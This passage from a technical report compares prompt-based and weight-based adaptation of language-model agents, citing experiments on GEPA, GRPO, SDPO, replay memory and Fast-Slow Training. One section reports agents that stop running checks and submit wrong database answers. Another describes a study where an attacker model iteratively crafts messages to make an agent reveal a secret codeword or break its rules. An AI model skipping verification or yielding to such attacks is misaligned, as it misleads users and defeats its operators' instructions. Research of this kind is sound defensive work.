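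This may be because fine-tuning on "`K7` marks returned orders" raises the probability of "returned orders" after `K7`, but does not directly raise the probability of `K7` after "returned orders". When the sentence is in the context, the model can read it while generating the code, so word order matters much less.

This is the clearest evidence against the idea that changing the weights can do everything text can and more. A fact stored in the weights may be available only in the form in which the model learned it. The same paper improves fine-tuning by adding to the training data the inferences a model makes when it has the facts in context. For the retailer, this would mean showing a model the fact, having it write out the reversal and the consequences for revenue, and training on all of them.

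The agent can reason from facts in its context only if the harness puts the right ones there. If a search finds the note about `K7` but misses the rule about revenue, the agent can't complete the syllogism. Finding both is easy among thirty notes but much harder among thirty thousand.

Training methods also differ in how well they handle facts that change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* trained Qwen3-8B on facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, using 500 facts at each step. GRPO updated the model's knowledge most effectively, while distillation-based methods had trouble replacing outdated facts. This is a reason not to judge what new weights can do by supervised fine-tuning alone.

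### A language and a game

When a model learns a language from a grammar book, the book supplies the words and rules. A model trained on many languages can already recognise suffixes and word order, but applying dozens of unfamiliar rules to one sentence may be a new operation.

The closest evidence is the Kalamang translation test, where a trained advisor closed about two-thirds of the gap between a frozen GPT-4o mini and a human expert, while one shared prompt from GEPA made no difference. The hard part seems to be choosing what to say about each sentence, which one fixed prompt can't do. However, the advisor learned through its own weights and may have done part of the translating, so the gain can't be credited to text alone.

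On the same task, reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 7B's own weights helped it more than an advisor did, but not by much.

Chess should be the hardest case for text, because the rules and common advice are already in every model's training data and a prompt has little to add. Kim and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles from the chess site Lichess, in which a single wrong move counts as failure. The harness could change how it presented the board and how many attempts the model had at a legal move, but it could not search for moves itself. Harness search scored 19.8% and weight training scored 22.2%.

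The gap between weight training and harness search is smaller than the claim about operations implies. Weight training used about 520,000 rollouts and harness search about 31,000. With 256 test puzzles, a 2.4-point difference could be chance, and the paper reports each method's best score on the test set, which inflates both scores. Reinforcement learning also levelled off in the earlier work that Lesort and colleagues cite. So text barely improves chess play, and this kind of weight training doesn't improve it much either.

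Prompting helps more at chess when it gets a model to calculate. In tests by Lesort and colleagues, the model that wrote at length before each move solved about twice as many puzzles as the best model that answered immediately. These were different models, so the extra writing may not explain the whole difference. An agent with access to a chess engine would need only a one-line instruction to use it.

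### GEPA against GRPO on the same training data

The most widely discussed comparison puts text and weights on the same examples. Agrawal and colleagues adapted Qwen3 8B with GEPA and with GRPO on six tasks, giving GRPO 24,000 rollouts each time. The table uses the version of the paper that appeared at ICLR 2026:

| Task | Training examples | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
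| HotpotQA: questions across several articles | 150 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: finding evidence for a claim | 150 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: answering without leaking private data | 111 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench: unfamiliar output constraints | 150 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 45 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math: mixed mathematics | about 120 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

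On average, GEPA gained 9.6 points and GRPO gained 3.7. GEPA often matched GRPO's best validation score early, after 243 to 1,179 rollouts.

HotpotQA and HoVer account for more than 90% of GEPA's total lead over GRPO. Across the other four tasks, the lead averages about 0.7 points, and on one of them, AIME, GRPO wins by 6. HotpotQA and HoVer both involve searching Wikipedia in several steps, and their graders list the documents that the system has yet to find. GEPA's reflecting model receives that list, while GRPO receives only a number. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of feedback as well as two places to store what the system learned.

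The GRPO baseline may have been weak. It gained one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, which is suspiciously small given that a better prompt could add 20. Agrawal and colleagues cite projects that used hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They also tuned the learning rate and other settings by hand. They report accumulating gradients for 20 steps before each update, and if those were full training steps, a 500-step run would have changed the weights only 25 times.

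Other parts of the set-up look reasonable. The adapter's layers, rank and learning rate fit Thinking Machines' advice on LoRA, and full fine-tuning on a shorter version of HoVer left a similar gap. Early stopping for GRPO meant keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score, which protects against overfitting. This would put GRPO at a disadvantage only if the model was still improving when the 24,000 rollouts ran out.

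The result is good evidence that, with about 150 examples and informative feedback, GEPA finds improvements that GRPO misses. It doesn't show that weights can't store those improvements. A developer could train the model to imitate its own behaviour under GEPA's prompt, and the weights would then store most of the gain.

Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison with far more data, using 18,946 search questions and about 530,000 rollouts to train the weights. Weight training and harness search tied at 38.3% on search, although harness search needed only 6% as many rollouts. In mathematics, weight training reached 15.4% and harness search 0.4%. They used a smaller model and a training method other than GRPO, but their results agree with the GEPA paper that text works well when an agent has to find information and weight training works well when it has to work out an answer.

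### What more training data adds

A text method can learn a lot from a few examples because the reflecting model can already interpret them. One failed query and its error message may be enough for the model to write the rule about cents. Twenty more failures with the same cause would add nothing to the rule, though fine-tuning could still use each one to adjust the weights.

In-context learning levelled off in this way in the regression experiment by Zhang, Yang and Bergemann. For a language model, counting bits gives a rough idea of the scale. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so a 10,000-token playbook can hold at most 150,000 bits, and readable prose holds far less. At one bit per pass-or-fail reward, the 24,000 rollouts in the GEPA comparison could have given the model at most 24,000 bits. At 15 bits per token, that is 1,600 tokens, which fits easily in a prompt.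 The 320,000 attempts in Thinking Machines' example could provide up to 320,000 bits, more than the whole playbook can hold.

The amount of training data also limits how long a prompt can be before it overfits. Yu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. Their formula is very cautious because it allows for every possible sequence of tokens. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 32,000-token vocabulary, it requires about 8.4 million examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that training and true success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. GEPA works with 150 examples because it compares only a few dozen sensible prompts.

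The retailer could check for this levelling off in its own data by building playbooks from 50, 200 and 1,000 past repairs and testing each on the same set of new repairs. If the score stops rising while the agent still fails at five-table joins, a longer playbook is unlikely to help, and the 1,000 repairs are probably more useful as training data.

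## Learning from a stream of tasks: gains and forgetting

The retailer's analysts send their complaints one at a time, and each wants a correct query on the first try, so the agent has to learn while it works. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning for such agents as using past attempts and feedback to update the harness's stored state, the model's weights or both. Results conflict on which to update. In one study, replaying past attempts raised success by 20 points, while SDPO, the self-distillation method described earlier, lowered it slightly. In another, putting past experience in the context made the agent slightly worse, while SDPO almost tripled its success rate.

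### Scoring first and learning afterwards

When a task arrives, the agent attempts it with whatever text and weights it has at that point. The researchers record the score, and only then does the agent learn from the attempt. Each task serves first as a test and then as training data, so the agent never gets credit for a task it has already practised. If p_j is the success rate on the j-th of N tasks, the score for the stream is

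S = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

and the gain from learning is S minus the score of the same agent when it starts fresh on every task. Early tasks count as much as late ones, so a method that learns slowly gets a low S even if it ends up ahead.

S doesn't show whether the agent can still do its earlier tasks, because the agent never sees them again. To measure that, researchers split the stream into stages and test the agent on every stage after it finishes each one. Suppose the retailer's agent learns about prices, then reviews, then returns, with these success rates:

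| After learning | Prices | Reviews | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Prices | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Reviews | 70% | 85% | 30% |
| Returns | 60% | 75% | 70% |

Forward transfer is how much earlier stages help with a stage the agent hasn't learned yet. Just before the agent starts on reviews, its score there has risen from 40% to 50%, and just before it starts on returns, its score there has risen from 20% to 30%. The average is 10 points. Forgetting is how much the agent loses after it has learned a stage. Its score on prices falls from 80% to 60% and its score on reviews from 85% to 75%, an average loss of 15 points. With K stages, and R_{i,j} for success on stage j after learning stage i, the formulas are

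forward transfer = 1/(K − 1) × Σ_{k=2}^{K} (R_{k−1,k} − R_{0,k})

forgetting = 1/(K − 1) × Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} (R_{k,k} − R_{K,k})

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses these definitions, with the sign of forgetting reversed. Other papers use the same names for different quantities. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) average the scores on all future stages without subtracting the starting scores, which would give 35% for this table. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) let the agent learn the new stage and then measure how much the earlier stage helped. If an agent that had learned only reviews reached 90%, the 85% in the table would count as a forward transfer of −5 points.

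### Replay and reinforcement learning in four environments

In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego, whose database agent is discussed above, published probably the most controlled comparison of text and weight updates on streams of tasks. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments: 22 issues in the Python library xarray, 21 file-management jobs in AppWorld, 22 measurements in a simulated science laboratory, and the 44 database repairs. They ran the tasks in each environment in five random orders.

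The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each task with the same context and weights, and its score for the task was the share that succeeded. It then learned from those attempts, made another 16 at the same task and learned from those too, but the second 16 didn't count toward the score.

The text method was plain replay of whole past attempts and their final feedback, up to about 76,000 tokens. The team tried four rules for choosing them. The harness kept either the best attempt from every round, even if it had failed, or only one successful attempt per task. Once the context was full, it either dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones. The best average came from keeping only successes and adding nothing once the context was full. The table uses that rule wherever it mentions replay:

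| Method | xarray | AppWorld | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Replay | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Replay and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Replay and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

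Even the worst replay rule averaged 43.5%, well above GRPO alone. Replay helped less on the database tasks, which are the kind of work the retailer needs. It gained only about four points there, as did GRPO, and replay that included failed attempts didn't help. Failed attempts were useful on xarray, where the agent reached 39.4% when the harness kept failures and dropped the oldest attempts, perhaps because the agent succeeded too rarely to learn much from successes alone.

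Adding GRPO to the best replay rule raised the mean by about two points. The standard error of that gain, estimated from the results for the five orders, is about 1.3 points, so the gain by itself could be due to chance. But GRPO raised the mean under all four replay rules. The largest gain was 6.3 points, under the rule that kept failures and stopped when the context was full. Under that rule, GRPO helped in all 20 combinations of environment and order. It also added 6.4 and 4.3 points to replay in two larger environments, though the team ran each in only one order.

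Adding SDPO helped under two replay rules and hurt under the other two. SDPO received more attempts per task than GRPO (48 versus 32) but took fewer training steps (three versus eight), so the experiment compares two complete training recipes and doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function.

The replay agent needed few examples. Under the rule that kept failed attempts and stopped adding new ones when the context was full, the context filled after about four xarray tasks. The agent finished the stream with attempts from only about three of the 21 earlier tasks, yet it solved 35.6%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing how to complete an attempt within the turn limit, since replay greatly reduced the number of unfinished attempts. When the team gave the agent attempts collected in any of the other three environments, success rose on xarray, even though those attempts were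 unlikely to contain facts about the library, but fell on AppWorld.

To see where the combined agent kept what it had learned, the researchers removed either the adapter or the memories from its final version in one of the task orders. On tasks it had already seen, the full agent did better than either part alone in all eight comparisons. For example, one agent solved 43.8% of xarray tasks with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the memories. On AppWorld, the adapter alone did worse than the unadapted model, so that agent depended on its memories.

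### What the agent stops checking

Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that, with replay, the agent searched xarray's code and looked around the laboratory less often, and soon almost stopped reading the documentation for AppWorld's apps. With GRPO alone, it did these things about as often as the unadapted agent. The documentation doesn't change between tasks, so an agent with a working example in its context can reasonably skip it.

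But the agent also skipped steps it needed. The database-repair shortcut described earlier became more common over the stream. By the last task of one order, none of the replay agent's 16 attempts ran a query before submitting, while every attempt by the unadapted agent did. Replay increased the number of both successful repairs and wrong submissions on this database.

In one AppWorld task, the agent had to read a $119 electricity bill, divide it among four people including the payer, and request each roommate's share. In one attempt, the replay agent read the bill correctly but requested $31.25 from each roommate, which would be right for a $125 bill, and submitted. In the corresponding attempt, the agent with both replay and GRPO calculated $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. The replay agent passed 10 of its 16 attempts, and the combined agent passed all 16.

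Across the four environments, adding GRPO kept repeated lookups low and partly restored the checks. On xarray, the agent more often ran the same test before and after an edit. In the laboratory, it more often inspected a substance while heating or cooling it. On the database, it queried less at first, as the replay agent did, but gradually returned towards the unadapted agent's rate.

GRPO probably has this effect because it compares attempts with the same past experience in context. If attempts that include a check succeed more often, the update makes checking more likely. SDPO's teacher is given a successful attempt or the grader's feedback before it predicts, so it has less need to check anything. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that training the agent to imitate this teacher may reinforce the shortcut.

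The traces don't prove that the extra checks caused the extra successes. On the last database task in another task order, only two of the 16 attempts with replay and GRPO passed, although all of them ran a query first, while six of the 16 with replay and SDPO passed without doing so. The agent had to find each order's most recent status, and a query that returns a plausible total doesn't reveal that two statuses have the same timestamp. Some failures were unrelated to checking. In a task about grouping loans, all 64 attempts by four agents failed because the grader required the rows to be sorted in a way that the request didn't specify.

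### An attacker that adapts

Fallah and colleagues reached the opposite result when they trained Qwen3-8B to keep following its instructions under attack. Each of their 100 scenarios gives the agent several rules, such as keeping a codeword secret or always writing formal English. A second model writes messages designed to make the agent break a rule, and uses feedback on each message to improve the next. The agent resisted 54.3% of attacks when the attacker had one message and 27.2% when it had three, the number allowed in the main experiment.

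The agent meets each scenario only once during the stream, which rules out GRPO because it needs a group of attempts at the same task. The team trained a LoRA adapter with SDPO and with two other reinforcement learning methods: PPO, which judges each reward against a learned value function, and REINFORCE++, which judges it against other rewards in the batch. The scenarios came in five groups of 20, and the team tested the agent on all five groups after each one. "Future groups" in the table is the paper's measure of forward transfer, and all figures average nine runs:

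| Method | Future groups | Forgetting | All groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past feedback in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The last column includes scenarios the agent had already trained on, so the figures for future groups are a better test of whether it learned something general. On future groups, the agent scored about one point higher with past feedback than without adaptation, and about 34 points higher with SDPO.

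The text method in this test was weaker than the replay that Mirtaheri and colleagues used. The agent's context contained the attacker's earlier messages, whether each had succeeded and the grader's feedback, but none of the agent's own replies, so it had no examples of a good defence. The harness also dropped the oldest records once the prompt reached 20,000 tokens. Because of these limits, the test probably understates what text can do, though past records may not help much here anyway. Fallah and colleagues point out that each scenario brings a new combination of rules, and the agent has to satisfy all of them while the attacker only has to break one.

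SDPO may have done so well because the feedback its teacher reads applies in every scenario. When the agent fails, the teacher rereads the exchange with a note that the user's message was an attack and that the system instructions take absolute priority. The agent can learn a general habit from this advice. In the tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the teacher usually read a solution to one particular task, which was less likely to help with the next.

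The system also trained on each attempt many times, drawing random batches from a pool of recent attempts. SDPO finished at 45.3% when each attempt stayed in the pool for only one update, and at 75.2% when attempts could stay for 50. REINFORCE++ improved as the limit rose to 25 updates but collapsed at 50, because the old attempts no longer resembled what the current model would write.

### Eight methods on changing tasks

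*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, published in July 2026, compares eight methods as the tasks change. In the first test, Qwen3-8B learned to use tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then to answer biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 points but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. ACE followed a similar but somewhat milder pattern. SDFT, a self-distillation method that uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

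This is a weakness of carrying a single prompt from stage to stage, though the agent could recover its finance score by going back to the old prompt. Each kind of question also required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so part of the loss may have come from a prompt that had started to favour the biology format. A harness that kept a separate prompt for each kind of question could avoid much of this loss, as long as it could tell which kind it had received.

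The study cites Hübotter and colleagues for SDPO but describes it as a sequential form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer better answers to worse ones. According to the appendix, the model generates several answers and is trained to favour the high-scoring ones over the low-scoring ones. The SDPO discussed elsewhere in this report is a different method, which Hübotter and colleagues used, as did Mirtaheri and colleagues and Fallah and colleagues with small variations. In that method, a copy of the model is given feedback, and the model is trained to match the copy's predictions. If the study's description is accurate, its SDPO results aren't evidence for or against that kind of self-distillation.

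The second test used the changing Wikipedia facts, on which GRPO did best among the methods that update weights. GEPA scored highest overall on the changed facts, but it apparently chose its prompts by their scores on those same facts. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT and the study's version of SDPO also seemed to lower scores on unchanged facts. Most of that drop disappeared in a cleaner version of the test, which left out edits that only changed formatting and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. In that version, GRPO and the study's SDPO both scored about 0.22 on the final set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, without much harm to the rest. The original test therefore probably exaggerated the conflict between learning new facts and keeping old ones.

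In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports, year by year from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. ACE and GEPA did worse on future years, and so did GRPO, which can reinforce faulty reasoning that happened to produce a correct prediction. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from about 50% to about 62%. With only 50 test reports per year, a gain of that size on a single year could be luck.

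In the last test, a playbook clearly helped. The agent worked in a web copy of Gmail on chains of steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A chain succeeded only if every step did. An ACE playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% and also helped at the other lengths. All the chains used one app, so a lesson about its menus stayed useful, whereas a lesson about company finances didn't help with biology. But this playbook was used with Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size of the one in the other tests. The team also had no separate test set for it, so some of the gain may come from chains the agent had already tried.

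Fine-tuning also helped on these chains. Without training, Qwen3-8B failed every chain of three or more steps. After training on 1,224 successful three-step attempts by the 32-billion-parameter model, it completed 40.0% of the three-step chains. Unlike the agents on the other streams here, it learned from a stronger model's attempts, not just its own.

### Whether to keep the raw history

Mirtaheri and colleagues replayed raw attempts partly because of Continual Learning Bench, the June 2026 benchmark that supplied the retailer's awkward database. In that benchmark, Asawa and colleagues compared several ways for a frozen agent to remember a stream of tasks in six fields, including databases, radio monitoring, poker and sales forecasting. To compare fields with different rewards, they used

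normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward starting fresh) / (maximum reward − reward starting fresh)

An agent that averages 0.4 when it starts fresh and 0.6 with experience, out of a possible 1, has a normalised gain of one third.

Keeping the full history produced the best overall result, a gain of 25.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results for GPT-5.4, the one model they tried with every kind of memory, are less clear:

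| Memory with GPT-5.4 | Normalised gain | Total cost | Gain on 40 database questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 | 8.3 |
| Mem0: stores extracted facts and retrieves ten | 20.2% | $18.30 | 12.9 |
| ACE playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 | 2.4 |
| Notepad that the agent edits itself | 7.8% | $14.30 | 6.4 |

Full history beat the notepad and the playbook but tied with Mem0. Mem0 did better on the database questions, which are the closest to the retailer's work, probably because a few retrieved facts about column names are enough to answer most of them. Most of ACE's deficit came from radio monitoring and sales forecasting, where the agent had to remember many exact numbers. In radio monitoring, it had to list every transmitter heard so far, including those now silent, and general lessons are a poor substitute for the readings. ACE came first on a software codebase, but its lead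 was within the margin of error.

The ranking also depends on the choice of tasks. In *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning*, described earlier, ACE beat full replay on average.

Asawa and colleagues also separated the agents' gains at the first task after a change, such as the database migration, from their later gains. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history both gained almost nothing at that first task and had to learn again from the new conditions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the notepad carried over the most but adapted more slowly afterwards. A long history can therefore raise the average without helping the agent right after a change. Frontier models also often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed that they were wrong.

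Hu and colleagues examined this competition between old and new experience more closely. Their frozen agent worked through 200 tasks of one kind and then 200 of another, and each time the harness retrieved relevant experience from a shared memory. In a text game about household chores, the first kind was to put an object somewhere, and the second was to put a clean object somewhere. The team ran a similar test in a simple grid world. They stored either raw attempts or short written lessons, and then measured success on new tasks of the second kind:

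| Experience in memory | Raw attempts | Written lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Chores: second kind only | 80.5% | 65.5% |
| Chores: both kinds | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Grid world: second kind only | 53.5% | 46.0% |
| Grid world: both kinds | 46.0% | 55.0% |

Replaying raw attempts worked better when all the experience in memory was of the same kind as the task, but lost that advantage when memory also held the other kind. An old attempt at putting away a cup goes straight from picking it up to placing it, so an agent that copies it never washes the cup. When the agent replayed raw attempts, adding the older experience cut success by 26 points on the hardest chores, those it couldn't do without memory, and slightly raised success on the easier ones.

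The agent can also forget old work this way, even though its weights never change and its old experience remains stored. The team had it learn the two kinds of task in reverse order, then retested it on the kind it had learned first. With raw attempts, its score fell 5.5 points on chores and 4.0 in the grid world. With written lessons, its score fell 3.5 points on chores and rose 3.5 in the grid world. Each kind had about 100 test tasks, so differences this small could be chance.

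Storing lessons separately, so that the harness could retrieve them individually, raised forward transfer in the grid world from 9 to 15 points. But the final success rate was lower with separate lessons (47.0%) than with bundled ones (55.0%). Transfer was higher only because the agent with separate lessons had a success rate of just 32.0% when it learned the second kind of task alone.

Other work finds that memory can get worse as it grows. *From Storage to Experience* cites evidence that unlimited storage hurts agents because stored errors spread to later attempts. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *LifeMem* that memory-based agents forget as experience accumulates and that the order of tasks affects what they learn. They reduced the forgetting by grouping attempts that followed a similar workflow and extracting one skill from each group. The retailer's agent could do the same with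 its price repairs, while keeping the raw attempts in case a skill leaves out a detail.

### Why the results disagree

The two studies that disagree most differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Mirtaheri and colleagues | Fallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Work in one shared environment | Following new rules under attack |
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B |
| Length of stream | 21 to 44 tasks | 100 scenarios |
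| Attempts per task | 32 or 48 | One |
| Experience in context | Whole attempts | Attacks, results and feedback |
| Main score | First attempts, averaged over the stream | All scenarios, after the stream |

The type of task is the best-supported explanation. With the same model and replay rule, Mirtaheri and colleagues more than tripled success in the laboratory but gained only four points on the database. In the tests on changing tasks, GRPO did well at replacing facts and badly at predicting share prices. Replay seems to help most when the environment stays the same and the agent can reuse a procedure. An agent resisting attacks has much less to reuse. But no study has run both kinds of task with the same methods, so this is an inference from separate experiments.

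Richer feedback can explain at most part of the disagreement. PPO and REINFORCE++ learned only from whether each defence succeeded, and they still finished about 20 points above the text method. The teacher's notes could explain why SDPO did better than those two, but neither study varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same.

No one has tested the length of the stream separately either. A longer stream gives training more time to catch up, and a final score favors a slow learner more than an average over the whole stream does. But SDPO was already transferring well after the first 20 scenarios, about the length of the shortest stream in the other study, so length alone probably doesn't explain the different results. The amount of training on each attempt is a more plausible cause. Fallah and colleagues showed that it makes a 30-point difference to SDPO, and Mirtaheri and colleagues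 allowed SDPO only three steps per task.

Several studies have found that what goes into the context affects performance. The four replay rules differed by six points on average, and the tests with chores and the grid world show that the best form of memory can change with the task. But Fallah and colleagues tried only one form, and it was a weak one. Replaying the agent's successful defences against the same attacker is an obvious next experiment and could narrow the gap considerably.

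Model size can't explain the disagreement between these two studies, because their models are almost the same size. But it could matter a great deal for the retailer. Asawa and colleagues used frontier models without training them, while the streaming studies that updated weights used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A larger model may make better use of its past attempts, or it may already have most of what a small model gains from training.

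## Adapting context and weights together

Replay combined with GRPO had the best average in the streaming tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, but it beat replay alone by only about two points. Other methods connect text and training more closely, and some gain much more.

The usual argument for combining the two is that text can hold what is specific and likely to change, while weights can hold what is general and lasting. The retailer's rule about cents belongs in a note because the next migration might change it. The habit of looking at a column's values before writing a condition is useful in any database, so it is worth training. If the weights don't have to store the rule about cents, they should need to change less, and the agent should keep more of its other abilities.

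Text may also make training more effective. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. A useful note in the context can make a few attempts succeed, and training can then reinforce those. Training also changes which mistakes the model makes, so the next search for a note can address the new ones.

### Early combinations

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, tested BetterTogether, a method that searches for worked examples to put in the prompt, fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts with that prompt, and then searches for examples again. They also tried shorter versions with only one search. Across three models and three tasks, a strategy that adapted both the prompt and the weights came first in seven of nine cases, but in five of those seven its lead over the best single-method result was 1.5 points or less.

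Better prompt search can remove even that lead. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With its own prompt optimiser, prompt optimisation alone scored 87.8%, compared with 87.9% when fine-tuning came first.

In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Their method, mmGRPO, adapts GRPO to systems that make several kinds of model call. It compares calls of the same kind across attempts. They optimised the prompts once and then trained the weights with mmGRPO. On three tasks with two 8-billion-parameter models, combining the two steps improved accuracy by an average of 11% over the unadapted models, 5% over prompt optimisation alone and 3% over mmGRPO alone.

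### Fast-Slow Training

Tiwari and colleagues alternate between the two throughout training. In their method, Fast-Slow Training, the prompts are the "fast" part and the weights are the "slow" part. One cycle works like this:

1. The software fetches the problems for the next six training steps, usually 32 problems per step.
2. GEPA runs on these problems with the current model, starting from the previous cycle's prompts. GPT-5.2 reads the attempts and proposes small edits.
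3. GEPA returns four or eight prompts from its Pareto frontier.
4. For each problem, the model makes eight attempts, divided equally among the prompts.
5. The software compares each reward with the average for all eight attempts and updates the weights, much as GRPO does.

After six weight updates, the next cycle begins with a new GEPA search on the changed model.

Comparing attempts across prompts, rather than only within each prompt, can change what the model learns. Suppose that one prompt contains the rule about cents and another doesn't. Two attempts with the first prompt earn 1.0 each, and two with the second earn 0.2 each. If the software compared attempts only within each prompt, every advantage would be zero. If it compared all four as a single group, the average would be 0.6, so the first two would get +0.4 and the others −0.4, and the model would learn from all four. On CodeIO,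 where the task is to predict the output of a program, training with two prompts scored 40.7% with a single group. With separate groups it scored 39.3%, slightly below reinforcement learning alone. On a hard version of HoVer, the evidence-finding task, the choice made little difference.

The main experiments used models of the Qwen3-8B size. Each column of the table compares Fast-Slow Training with reinforcement learning alone:

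| | CodeIO | Mathematics | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to match reinforcement learning's best | 3.0 times fewer | 1.4 times fewer | 3.0 times fewer |
| Total rollouts to that point, including GEPA's | 51% fewer | 16% fewer | 51% fewer |
| Fitted ceiling, reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 46.4% | 17.3% |
| Fitted ceiling, Fast-Slow Training | 47.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |

The savings in time are smaller than the savings in steps because each step takes longer. On CodeIO, a step took 329 seconds on average, compared with 163 for reinforcement learning alone. With a third as many steps, the whole run would still take about a third less time. In mathematics, a similar slowdown would outweigh the saving in steps. Reusing GEPA's attempts for training can shorten each step, and on HoVer-hard it did so by 29%.

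The ceilings come from fitting a curve to each run's scores:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the amount of training, R₀ is the starting score and A is the level the curve approaches. The other two constants set the curve's midpoint and steepness. These ceilings probably overstate the advantage of Fast-Slow Training. In another of the paper's comparisons, the best reinforcement learning checkpoint scored 19.7% on HoVer-hard, above its fitted ceiling. The best Fast-Slow Training checkpoint scored 22.9%, so the measured gap was 3.2 points, less than half the fitted gap of 7.7.

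The star-graph puzzle described earlier shows why Fast-Slow Training is faster. In this version, the model almost never succeeded at first, and only an exactly correct path earned any reward. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With Fast-Slow Training, it began to rise after about 50 steps, because GEPA could read where each path had failed and write advice that produced a few successes.

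### Distance from the original model

At the same reward, Fast-Slow Training left the model up to 70% closer to the original in KL divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues found predicts forgetting. The methods did not differ on mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the starting model for that task, which was worse at following instructions and so benefited less from prompts.

To test how well the trained models could learn a second task, they took two models trained on mathematics, one with reinforcement learning and one with Fast-Slow Training, and trained both on HoVer-hard with ordinary reinforcement learning. The first model fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the remaining 360. The second learned almost as well as a model with no earlier training. When the first task was physics, the gap was smaller, at 19.9% versus 24.2%.

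It is tempting to credit the smaller KL divergence, but the evidence for that is weak. The largest difference in learning a second task came after mathematics, the one subject where Fast-Slow Training had not reduced the divergence at a given reward. A run over three tasks in a row also counts against this explanation. After HoVer, the model moved on to CodeIO, with these results:

| Method | CodeIO score at the end of the run |
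|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| With a KL penalty | 20.2% |
| With replay of earlier tasks' problems | 19.1% |
| With a GEPA prompt optimised once at the start of each task | 34.2% |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6% |

The KL penalty was small, so a stronger one might have helped. But all five methods kept their HoVer scores between 44% and 46%, so forgetting doesn't explain the differences. A suitable prompt at the start of the new task accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. When Tiwari and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks, Fast-Slow Training again had the higher average, though reinforcement learning alone did better on HoVer, which was now the last task.

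### Optimising the prompt only once

Some or all of these gains could have come simply from giving the model a good prompt during training. To check, Tiwari and colleagues ran GEPA once on the original model, froze the resulting prompt and then trained with it:

| | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| Optimised prompt alone | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4% | 19.7% |
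| Optimised prompt, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Fast-Slow Training | 43.7% | 22.9% |

The frozen prompt helped early in training but gave no lasting gain, even when GEPA had the same total budget that it gets over 300 steps of Fast-Slow Training. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the weights eventually learn whatever the fixed prompt contained. If that is right, a fixed prompt should help mainly when training is short or has stalled, as it had on CodeIO in the three-task run. That might also explain the small gain that Ziems and colleagues found, though their tasks and prompt optimiser also differed.

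Optimising the prompt after training worked better. On HoVer-hard, measured in a slightly different way, reinforcement learning scored 16.4%, and a GEPA search on the trained model raised this to 19.3%. Fast-Slow Training scored 21.2%, but with only 221 test problems, the last two methods could easily be equally good. For the retailer, training first and then running GEPA once is much simpler than Fast-Slow Training and might give most of the benefit.

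### How text and weights share the work

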